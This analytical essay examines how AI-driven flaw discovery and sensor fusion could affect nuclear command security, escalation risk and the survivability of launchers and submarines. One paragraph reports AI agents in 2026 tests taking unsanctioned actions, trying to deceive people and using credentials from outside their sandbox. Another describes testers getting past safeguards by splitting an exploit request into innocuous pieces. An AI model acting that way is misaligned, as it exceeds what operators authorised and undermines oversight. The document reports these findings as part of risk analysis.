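North Korea's 2022 law goes further. It allows nuclear use when an attack on important targets seems imminent, and it also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces. This resembles the plan of the wargame team that authorised its commanders to retaliate for an attack on NC3. The law does not specify how North Korea would tell an attack from a fault, or whether it would treat spying as an attack.

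These threats may persuade some attackers to stay away from nuclear command, which would remove one cause of inadvertent escalation. They can work only if the attacker knows which systems they cover. An intruder in a shared data centre may believe it has entered a conventional target while the victim considers the same computers part of NC3. Acton considers the American threat of 2018 disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster, but he believes milder language could make them more careful.

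A government that makes such a threat also commits itself to act when it may know little about what has happened. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender benefits from committing in advance to retaliate more strongly after some kinds of evidence, but may do better to commit to less retaliation when it is unclear who attacked. After an intrusion into nuclear networks, the attacker's identity is likely to be unclear, at least in the first days.

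### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

Researchers who study actual cyber operations are much less worried about escalation than those who reason from nuclear theory. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that decades of research have found little of the death and destruction that early writers predicted, and that digital conflict typically does not escalate. Schneider's literature review reaches a similar conclusion from databases of past incidents, studies of conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments.

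One good explanation for this restraint is that most cyber operations do limited and temporary damage. People also react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bomb, and rivals often depend on the same civilian networks. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* adds that slow attribution can calm a dispute, because a government that does not yet know whom to blame has time for diplomacy.

Cyberattacks can also give leaders a less violent way to respond. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment. American newspapers then reported that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers. The crisis did not turn into a war, though canceling the air strikes probably did more to prevent one than the cyberattack did.

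Several of these explanations fail for an attack on NC3. Even a temporary loss of communications could be decisive for a government that expects missiles within half an hour. Slow attribution allows time for diplomacy only if leaders believe they can safely wait. The comparison with bombs is reassuring because hacking usually does less damage, but that would not be true if it disabled a country's means of retaliation. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* itself considers escalation most plausible where cyber operations appear to affect conventional or nuclear forces, or to be the first step in a war.

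The past cases also differ from the situation that Acton describes. If none of 300 comparable intrusions had led to war, one could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. But there is no publicly known case of one nuclear state disrupting another's NC3 during a war between them, so the record supports no such limit. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* examined Chinese and American leaders' views and the two countries' practices in cyberspace instead of counting incidents, and concluded only that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed".

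The Cato Institute accepts that cyber operations have not led to escalation so far but warns that this could change. It attributes past restraint to the fact that the contest was between spies who wanted long-term access. The first Trump administration made it easier to authorise pre-emptive cyberattacks, and rivals may find these harder to tolerate than spying.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of entanglement, though with drones instead of malware. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged bombers from Russia's nuclear triad. Russia's published policy could have justified a nuclear response, but Russia did not respond that way. This counts against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces or their sensors will lead to nuclear use. But Russia could see what had been hit and who had done it,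 and it knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A hidden intrusion by the United States would give Russian leaders none of that reassurance.

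## How AI changes the discovery and use of software flaws

Both secret sabotage and accidental alarm require someone to get into a well-protected network first. Lindsay and Schneider treat the difficulty of getting in as a main reason to doubt the more alarming accounts. In 2026, AI models began to do in hours some of the work that takes skilled hackers days. How much this matters for nuclear command depends on which part of the work the models do.

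### The stages of a cyber operation

An attacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, build an exploit for it, get the exploit onto a machine where it will run, stay hidden, and cause the intended effect, such as copying a file or stopping a pump. A failure at any stage can end the operation, and faster work at one stage saves little time if the others stay slow. Suppose a team spends 3 months finding a flaw and building an exploit, 12 months learning about the target's network and getting in, and 3 months preparing the effect. An AI model that cut the first 3 months to a day would shorten the operation from 18 months to about 15.

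Researchers have tested some of these stages much more thoroughly than others.

| Stage | What AI did in 2026 | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software | Earlier models were already good at this |
| Building an exploit | Went from almost no successes to many | Some tests switched off standard defences |
| Gaining access | Built some exploits that work remotely | Simulated network attacks began with the attacker already inside |
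| Staying hidden | Little measured | No penalty for setting off alarms |
| Causing an effect | Took over a simulated company network and completed an attack on simulated industrial controls | No defenders |

### What the 2026 tests measured

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in free use.

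*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic's own researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also found several dozen other problems. The improvement over earlier models was larger in building exploits than in finding flaws. Anthropic's previous model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

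Outsiders could not check most of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Anthropic also sells the model, so an outside assessment is useful. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests), most of which measure exploit-building. It places Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

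The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations were also spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of them too. The clearest counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

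Anthropic's later results show the same pattern, at least until the autumn. The system card for Mythos 5.1, a technical report published with the model, describes a test on about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model found a fault in 78.7 percent of trials, slightly less often than its two predecessors, but it took full control of 17 targets, compared with their 13 and 4. In a separate test, it built working Firefox exploits in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out the sandbox, which keeps a compromised browser from reaching the rest of the computer.

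Discovery may have improved again since then. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the November model rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A rediscovery test is weak evidence by itself because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a model may remember a flaw from its training. Better evidence comes from an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs.

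Software defences slow AI models down but no longer stop them from exploiting flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, with standard protections switched on. It gained full control of the program in 21 cases, while no other model in the same set-up did so in any. On a broader set of 898 flaws, with protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

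Those tests all concern single programs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network. Gaining full control of it requires 32 steps, which take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. It failed on a second network with industrial control equipment because it got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment.

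A later version of the same model finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. The estimate is rough because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more.

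AISI's networks had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In November, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher cyber tier, which requires a model to run operations "completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the scores keep rising but asks what result would have changed the company's mind. His question is fair. Persistence is the ability that matters most here, because an intruder preparing to disable NC3 in a war may have to stay hidden for months while the owners look for it.

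### How quickly the ability spreads

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders some time, but not much. Willison (2026) noted that by the end of April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June, less than three months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against hacking.

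Safeguards slow down an ordinary criminal more than a state. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, one group of outside testers spent about 74 hours without getting a complete exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, however, they obtained one by asking it for harmless-looking pieces and having a less capable model supply the dangerous parts. An intelligence service has far more time and can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

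AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies. These models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model got less far. The open models AISI tested had only reached the level of models before Mythos Preview, so the estimate does not show that open models will match the jump Mythos Preview made.

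All nine nuclear-armed states can afford this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, calls the trend a national security risk that requires urgent action. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report already records state-level actors using AI in semi-autonomous attacks. The warning is well founded for ordinary networks, but nuclear command differs from the tested systems in several ways.

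### From browsers to nuclear command

An attacker can download a browser and test an exploit on it thousands of times in private. Attackers usually have no copy of the software that carries nuclear orders, so they cannot use an AI model to search it for flaws.

However, this kind of secrecy now offers less protection. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take a compiled program, the form in which companies ship software, and reconstruct a plausible version of its source code. It then found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones. A spy still has to steal a copy of a command program, or buy the same model of radio from its manufacturer, but can therefore learn more from it than before, and with fewer specialists.

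The isolation of NC3 is a separate obstacle. AISI's simulated attacks begin with the attacker already inside the network, whereas Schneider expects that an attacker on NC3 would need to reach cables on the target's territory or intercept encrypted links. AI cannot splice a cable, although it can help write a convincing email to a supplier's employee. In the industrial test, the earlier version of the model failed and the later one partly succeeded, so a barrier may hold only for a while. However, that barrier was software, and the model was allowed to keep trying.

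AI could make an exploit more reliable once the attacker has gained access. Cheng and colleagues describe a browser flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only sometimes. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using an approach that a human expert had dismissed as too complex. Reliability matters more against NC3 than almost anywhere else because the attacker may get only one chance. But an exploit that always works on a test machine can still fail on a live network with a different configuration. A leader who hears only about the tests may develop the kind of overconfidence that Schneider and colleagues observed in their wargame.

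The owner of a custom-built system can search its source code for flaws with the best AI models available, while enemies cannot. The owner of a browser lacks this advantage. Anthropic's safeguards reflect this difference by letting the public search source code for flaws but blocking searches of compiled programs, which the company regards as more often the work of attackers. For NC3, the benefit depends on whether the government has the source code or left it with a contractor decades ago, and whether it is willing to run a modern AI model on a secret network.

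### Old machines and their replacements

In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that a system coordinating American nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force had replaced the disks by 2019. Officials had sometimes defended such equipment by arguing that a machine without an internet address is hard to hack. Modern replacements are easier to maintain, but they make NC3 more like the software on which AI has done best.

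| | Legacy system | Digital replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies an attacker can practise on | Few | Many, where it uses commercial parts |
| Outside connections | Few | Usually more |
| Flaws in the code | Perhaps many, since few people have looked | Fewer simple ones, but some shared with civilian software |
| Repairs | Slow; few engineers know the system | Faster, but frequent updates give attackers another way in |
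| Main effect of AI | Makes obscure code easier to read | Speeds up both attack and repair |

No published benchmark measures how well AI models find flaws in 1970s military code. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw suggests that age alone does not make code safe, but OpenBSD's code is public and written in a language still in common use. It is sensible to search a new system with AI before installing it, when flaws cost little to fix and no enemy is probing the system.

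In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Testers often needed only a weak password, so these systems were open to attack even without AI. GAO did not name the systems, and some programme officials dismissed the tests as unrealistic. In 2022, GAO also found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American warheads, had not fully adopted basic cybersecurity practices for its factory equipment and weapons-related computers.

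Hackers have entered the NNSA's networks at least twice. In 2020 they came in through a routine update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and in July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. The Department of Energy said that the first intrusion was confined to business networks and that the second affected a very small number of systems. Neither reached nuclear command systems, which the NNSA does not run. But the agency's offices use the same commercial software as other organisations, and an intruder there could learn about suppliers, staff and nuclear designs. Current AI models would help an attacker most against office systems of this kind.

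### Cheaper flaws and shorter secrets

AI will therefore probably increase intrusions into the networks around nuclear command sooner than it gives anyone the power to disable that command. This makes Acton's inadvertent escalation likely to become a greater danger sooner than Gartzke and Lindsay's bargaining failure, which requires an attacker with dependable access to a rival's weapons or orders. Inadvertent escalation requires only that someone enter a shared data centre and frighten its owner, and such centres are more likely to use commercial software. More states could enter such a centre, and the owner would find it harder to work out who had.

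An AI agent could also go further than its operators intended. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions and tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity test by AISI. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Even the lower rate would be troubling in an operation against a network that connects to nuclear command. An agent told to copy files from an air-defence computer might use a password it found there to enter a warning system, and the victim could not know that the operators had not ordered this.

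Exploits should also stop working sooner as defenders search the same code with the same models. If a defender has a chance r each month of finding and fixing a given flaw, an exploit that depends on n separate flaws still works after t months with probability (1 − r)^(nt). With r at 3 percent, an exploit that needs one flaw has a 69 percent chance of lasting a year. If AI raises r to 15 percent, that chance falls to 14 percent. For an exploit that needs two flaws, the chance falls from 48 percent to 2 percent.

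These rates are invented, and the real rate could be low for NC3 for two reasons. First, its owners must install a fix as well as find the flaw, and they may rarely update a nuclear system. Second, a state with a better model may know of flaws that its rival's model cannot find. Anthropic says that an unnamed security firm confirmed a set of bugs found by Mythos 5.2, and that every other leading model it tested had missed the same one-sixth of them. At least one other model found each of the rest, so those bugs would be poor choices for a state that needs a flaw to stay secret for years.

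A state could be tempted to use an exploit early if it expects the exploit to stop working soon. Suppose an exploit would be worth 100 to its owner in a war a year from now, but only 40 if used today for spying or minor sabotage, which would reveal it. If the exploit has a 69 percent chance of still working in a year, the owner should wait even if war is only 60 percent likely (0.69 × 0.6 × 100 ≈ 41). If that chance is 14 percent, the owner should use it now even if war is certain. Faster repair of flaws therefore encourages states to use their exploits for spying and sabotage in peacetime.

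In a crisis, the possible loss of an exploit is a poor reason to risk nuclear war, because at a repair rate of 15 percent a month the exploit has only about an 8 percent chance of failing in the next two weeks. The danger is greater if the target responds to the crisis by searching and updating all its systems at once, since an attacker who sees this begin may believe it has only days left to use the exploit. The wargame cannot show whether a deadline would make players hurry, because every handout left the exploit's lifespan unknown.

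Easier discovery of flaws also works against the pressure to use an exploit quickly, because an attacker who can build a replacement in a day loses little when one fails. It even weakens the cyber commitment problem, since a state could reveal one way into a rival's network as a threat if it expected to find another before the rival finished its repairs. This argument works for a large office network with many flaws, but it is much less convincing for NC3, where connections to the right machine are scarce and the owner can remove one by unplugging a cable.

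### Automated defence and its costs

The best evidence that AI helps defenders also comes from ordinary software. Mozilla shipped 271 extra fixes in its April release with Mythos Preview's help, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later programme in which some users receive only a finished patch or a security alert and never direct the model, which makes misuse harder.

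Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Security experts once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now use them routinely to find flaws first. The comparison is reasonable for software whose makers can ship a fix to everyone within days, but it is less useful for understanding the period before the fix arrives. An industry observer quoted by SecurityBrief notes that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks to patch on average, while the model built exploits from a published flaw in less than a day. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

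The Log4j emergency of December 2021 showed how disruptive a repair can be. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events, and a flaw in it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The first fix was incomplete, and the developers had to release several more within weeks. Attackers soon began scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. The government of Quebec took almost 4,000 of its websites offline as a precaution while it checked which ones used Log4j. AI models that find flaws faster could make such emergencies more common.

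Security updates can also cause failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The error was accidental, and the firm's checks had failed to catch it.

Such an outage would lose a company business, but in NC3 it could blind a warning centre, and operators might suspect an enemy if it came during a crisis. A cautious government would test each patch on a duplicate system, update one of several backup channels at a time, and avoid major updates while its forces were on alert. These precautions leave known flaws open for longer. However, attackers can also hide malicious code in an update, as the SolarWinds intruders did, so a nuclear agency that speeds up its updates without checking them may let attackers in.

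Formal verification would reduce the need for patches. It uses mathematics to prove that a program has a given property on every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. It has taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small and highly secure operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write some of the code and the machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the work, but verified programs are still rare in everyday use.

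Parts of NC3 suit this method well. A program that checks whether a launch order carries the right code is small, changes rarely and has a clear purpose, so engineers can state exactly what it must do. But a proof may cover much less than that, such as only that the program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program proven safe in this way can still accept a false order because its designers made a mistake about who may send one. Carlini and colleagues found many errors of this kind, including login systems that let a stranger become an administrator. A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify, and it cannot stop an intruder who has stolen a valid password.

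## AI and the survival of hidden nuclear forces

An attacker that cannot block a rival's launch orders might try to destroy the weapons before the rival can fire them. Missile silos never move and satellites can photograph them, so a secure second strike depends mainly on submarines and on lorries that move missiles between hiding places. AI could make both easier to find, and is more likely to do so on land than at sea. In either case, the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once while the defender tried to prevent it.

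### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a hidden missile, an attacker has to notice it, confirm what it is, follow it, get a weapon to its location before it moves, and hit it. If each of these five steps succeeds 97 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 86 percent of the time. For the sequence to reach 99 percent, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time.

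AI could help most in the search for hidden launchers by combining weak clues from different sensors. For example, there might be a 1 percent chance that a launcher is hiding in a particular wood. A radar satellite then picks up a long vehicle nearby, a receiver intercepts a short military signal, and a camera shows fresh tracks. If each clue is five times as likely when a launcher is there as when it is not, and the clues are independent, together they raise the chance to about 56 percent. A program could repeat this for thousands of places, learn from past sightings which hiding places crews prefer, and pass the best candidates to missile commanders within minutes. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can process, so better software could help even without new satellites.

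The same calculation shows how a defender could fool such a program. If the defender parks a dummy lorry in the wood, drives it around to leave tracks and fits it with a radio, all three clues come from the dummy. The program would then wrongly give a fairly high probability that the lorry is real.

### Mobile launchers on land

Russia and China keep missiles on road-mobile launchers. Crews hide the launchers under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can collect pictures to train an image-recognition model. Finding a known type of vehicle in a huge set of images is the kind of task AI already does well.

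*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) examines the claim that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with long-range drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. The value of such tracking depends on how far a launcher can drive before the weapon arrives. At 50 kilometres an hour, a launcher last seen 24 minutes before the attacker fires a missile with a 30-minute flight could be anywhere within 45 kilometres, an area of about 6,400 square kilometres. If the attacker watches continuously and fires from a submarine ten minutes away, the area shrinks to about 220 square kilometres. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Because the attacker has a limited number of warheads, a smaller area could determine whether the attack is feasible. But doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area,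 and driving faster requires no advanced technology.

Recognition software can also mistake lorries for mobile missile launchers. If 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 lorries, a program that recognises 99 percent of the launchers and misidentifies only 1 percent of the lorries would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries. A second look would remove many of the errors, but the launchers keep moving while the attacker checks. Decoys are harder to rule out because the defender builds them to pass the check.

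Nikita Lalwani, citing a study by Thomas MacDonald, told 80,000 Hours that defenders could also cover roads with netting or, in a crisis, attack satellites to open gaps in coverage. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* likewise identifies the main hurdle as tracking all of a country's launchers, not just one. Tracking them all should be easiest in a small country with few roads, such as North Korea, and hardest in Russia, which is vast and has air defences that would threaten the drones.

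Launchers are most exposed in peacetime, when many are in their garrisons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise peacetime attack the most technically feasible kind because most of the arsenal is then in known places. Such an attack would depend more on surprise than on AI, and a government that feared one could keep more launchers on the road.

### Submarines at sea

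Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic radiation, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it, shipping adds noise, and modern submarines are very quiet. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

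Missile submarines are safer now than during part of the Cold War, when the US Navy could follow Soviet ones. The Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow seas to reach the open Atlantic. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that the navy could count them and "know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain this advantage over Russia or China. Their submarines are becoming quieter and patrol near home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can threaten an American submarine that follows them.

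Stefanick illustrates the size of the search with five missile submarines spread over 3 million square kilometres, roughly the waters he assumes for either Russia or China. Ten American attack submarines hunt them, two in each of five known patrol areas. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms and no interference. The hunters would need 63 days to cover the whole area once. But the targets move, and can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine within t days is then about

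1 − e^(−t/63).

After 180 days, this gives about a 95 percent chance of having found any given submarine and a 77 percent chance of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 percent. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the 60-day figure would rise to about 45 percent. Even with this large improvement, the hunters would have to search for two months during a war for roughly even odds, under assumptions that Stefanick calls unrealistically favourable to them. They would also have to keep tracking each submarine they found until they had found the last. American submarines are safer still because they patrol an area about ten times as large.

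AI's ability to improve sonar also has limits. A sensor may classify sounds as submarine or noise millions of times an hour. More sensitive settings detect fainter submarines but cause more false alarms. If the false alarms are too dense, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. In published tests, neural networks still do worse when the signal is faint relative to the noise. Stefanick expects any gains to favour the defender, which can continuously record the background noise in its home waters and train its models on the recordings.

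Other analysts expect satellites and drones to find submarines that sonar cannot. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) concluded that the advantages of missile submarines would probably disappear within about 30 years. Asia Times suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Pimpale proposes a large fleet of radar satellites to spot the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would use LiDAR. This technology sends out pulses of light and measures what comes back, according to a primer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Pimpale says some kinds of LiDAR can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

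*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the most detailed recent reply, finds that of the technologies in this debate, only AI analysis of passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier talk on the same research, Sanchez said that quantum sensors would not overcome current technical limits, and that space sensors and LiDAR would need advances far beyond what seems plausible now. Stefanick also finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a deep, slow submarine in the open ocean. He doubts that drones could follow one for long, since most lack the endurance and would risk revealing themselves when they communicate.

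Sanchez and Stefanick have the stronger argument for now. Pimpale's main point is that AI will make satellites much cheaper, but having more satellites won't help if none of them can detect a submarine at its patrol depth. Ocean warming may matter too. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that it will affect how well submarines can hide, because it changes how sound travels through water.

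### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Finding most of the weapons is not enough. For example, if a state has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same independent chance p of destroying each launcher, the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Same, with a 5% chance of a flaw that disables all 100 |
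|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 97% | 3 | 5% | 10% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |

An attacker that destroys 90 percent of the launchers can expect about ten missiles in return. Even at 99 percent, at least one is more likely than not to survive.

The last column adds a cyber flaw that every launcher shares, such as one in the software that checks launch codes. If there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker can use it to disable all of them, the average number of usable launchers after a 90 percent effective attack falls only from 10 to 9.5. But the chance that none is left rises from 0.003 percent to about 5 percent. Without the flaw, the attacker would have to raise its success rate against each launcher from 90 to 97 percent to have the same chance of leaving none.

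The average does not show this danger because independent failures rarely all happen together, whereas a shared failure affects every launcher at once. Better camouflage on each lorry does nothing about the flaw, but running different software on half of the launchers may remove most of the risk. Keeping missiles on submarines as well as lorries helps for the same reason. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, makes a similar point about AI itself. It lists the extent to which AI becomes a single point of failure as one of three main factors in nuclear risk.

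Outsiders may estimate that a nuclear first strike has a 5 percent chance of complete success, which is too low for any sensible leader to start a nuclear war. The danger is that an attacker with secret access to the defender's launchers may believe the chance is close to 100 percent.

An attack can also fail if one program identifies every target, because one kind of decoy may fool it everywhere. If an attacker would otherwise have a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has fooled the attacker's program, the chance of destroying them all is only about 81 percent. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's whole nuclear force, so the attacker might not discover the error until after launching its missiles.

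### Are hidden forces becoming more vulnerable?

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Accuracy is an important part of their case. AI Frontiers cites their 2017 finding that modern missiles are much more precise than Cold War ones and could eventually land within metres of a target. Smaller warheads could then destroy silos with little fallout, and Pimpale estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the moral barriers to a first strike.

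No state has attempted a disarming strike since 2006, but this does not prove that none could succeed. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1940s either, and Winter-Levy cites as reasons its leaders' fear of public opposition and of being seen as the aggressor.

Pimpale himself argues that AI could make it affordable for an attacker to defend itself against the missiles that survive its first strike. The attacker could not afford this if a missile cost $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but could if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. He expects AI to lower the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. As evidence, he cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent.

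Those figures support a smaller saving. Production accounts for the other 31 to 51 percent, so eliminating all spending on research and administration would make the companies' products two to three times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of office work and that components are expensive mainly because of testing and design. Both points are reasonable, but welding, materials and launches would still cost money.

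Interceptors could nevertheless make a first strike much more likely to prevent retaliation. In the example of 100 launchers, an attack with a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 0.003 percent chance of destroying them all. If interceptors then have an 80 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 13 percent. If decoys reduce the interceptors' success rate to 30 percent, that chance falls to 0.07 percent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think missile defence still favours the side firing the missiles, partly because decoys are much cheaper than interceptors.

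Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI can be as useful for deception as for detection. A defender could use it to plan the movements of decoys or to generate false radio traffic. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, he also thinks that some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Programs often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, which weakens this argument, but an approximate answer is of little use to an attacker that needs to destroy every weapon. In the Texas National Security Review roundtable *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World*, Harold Trinkunas adds that a defender could corrupt the data an attacker uses to train its AI. He says the war in Ukraine made some contributors less pessimistic because it showed how quickly armies find counters to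 new technology.

In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly answer no, because an attacker needs almost complete certainty and defenders can respond with cheap measures. They make one important exception, for a period in which AI improves faster than other states can adapt. Better software for analysing existing intelligence would be particularly dangerous because a rival might not know about it, whereas it would certainly notice a fleet of new satellites or millions of sensors in the sea. A state with such software would face a version of the cyber commitment problem, since revealing that it could track launchers would prompt the rival to buy more netting and decoys.

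The main reason to doubt forecasts that submarines will be safe for decades is that AI may speed up research. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that at the rate of progress before 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. They list new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems that thousands of AI agents might work on cheaply. Submarine fleets change slowly by comparison. The first American Columbia-class submarine was due to take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority, but they warn that a rival would keep one secret.

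Comparing submarine detection to protein folding makes it look somewhat easier for AI than it is. AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of known structures, and scientists could check its predictions in a laboratory. No such archive exists for the sounds of the newest missile submarines.

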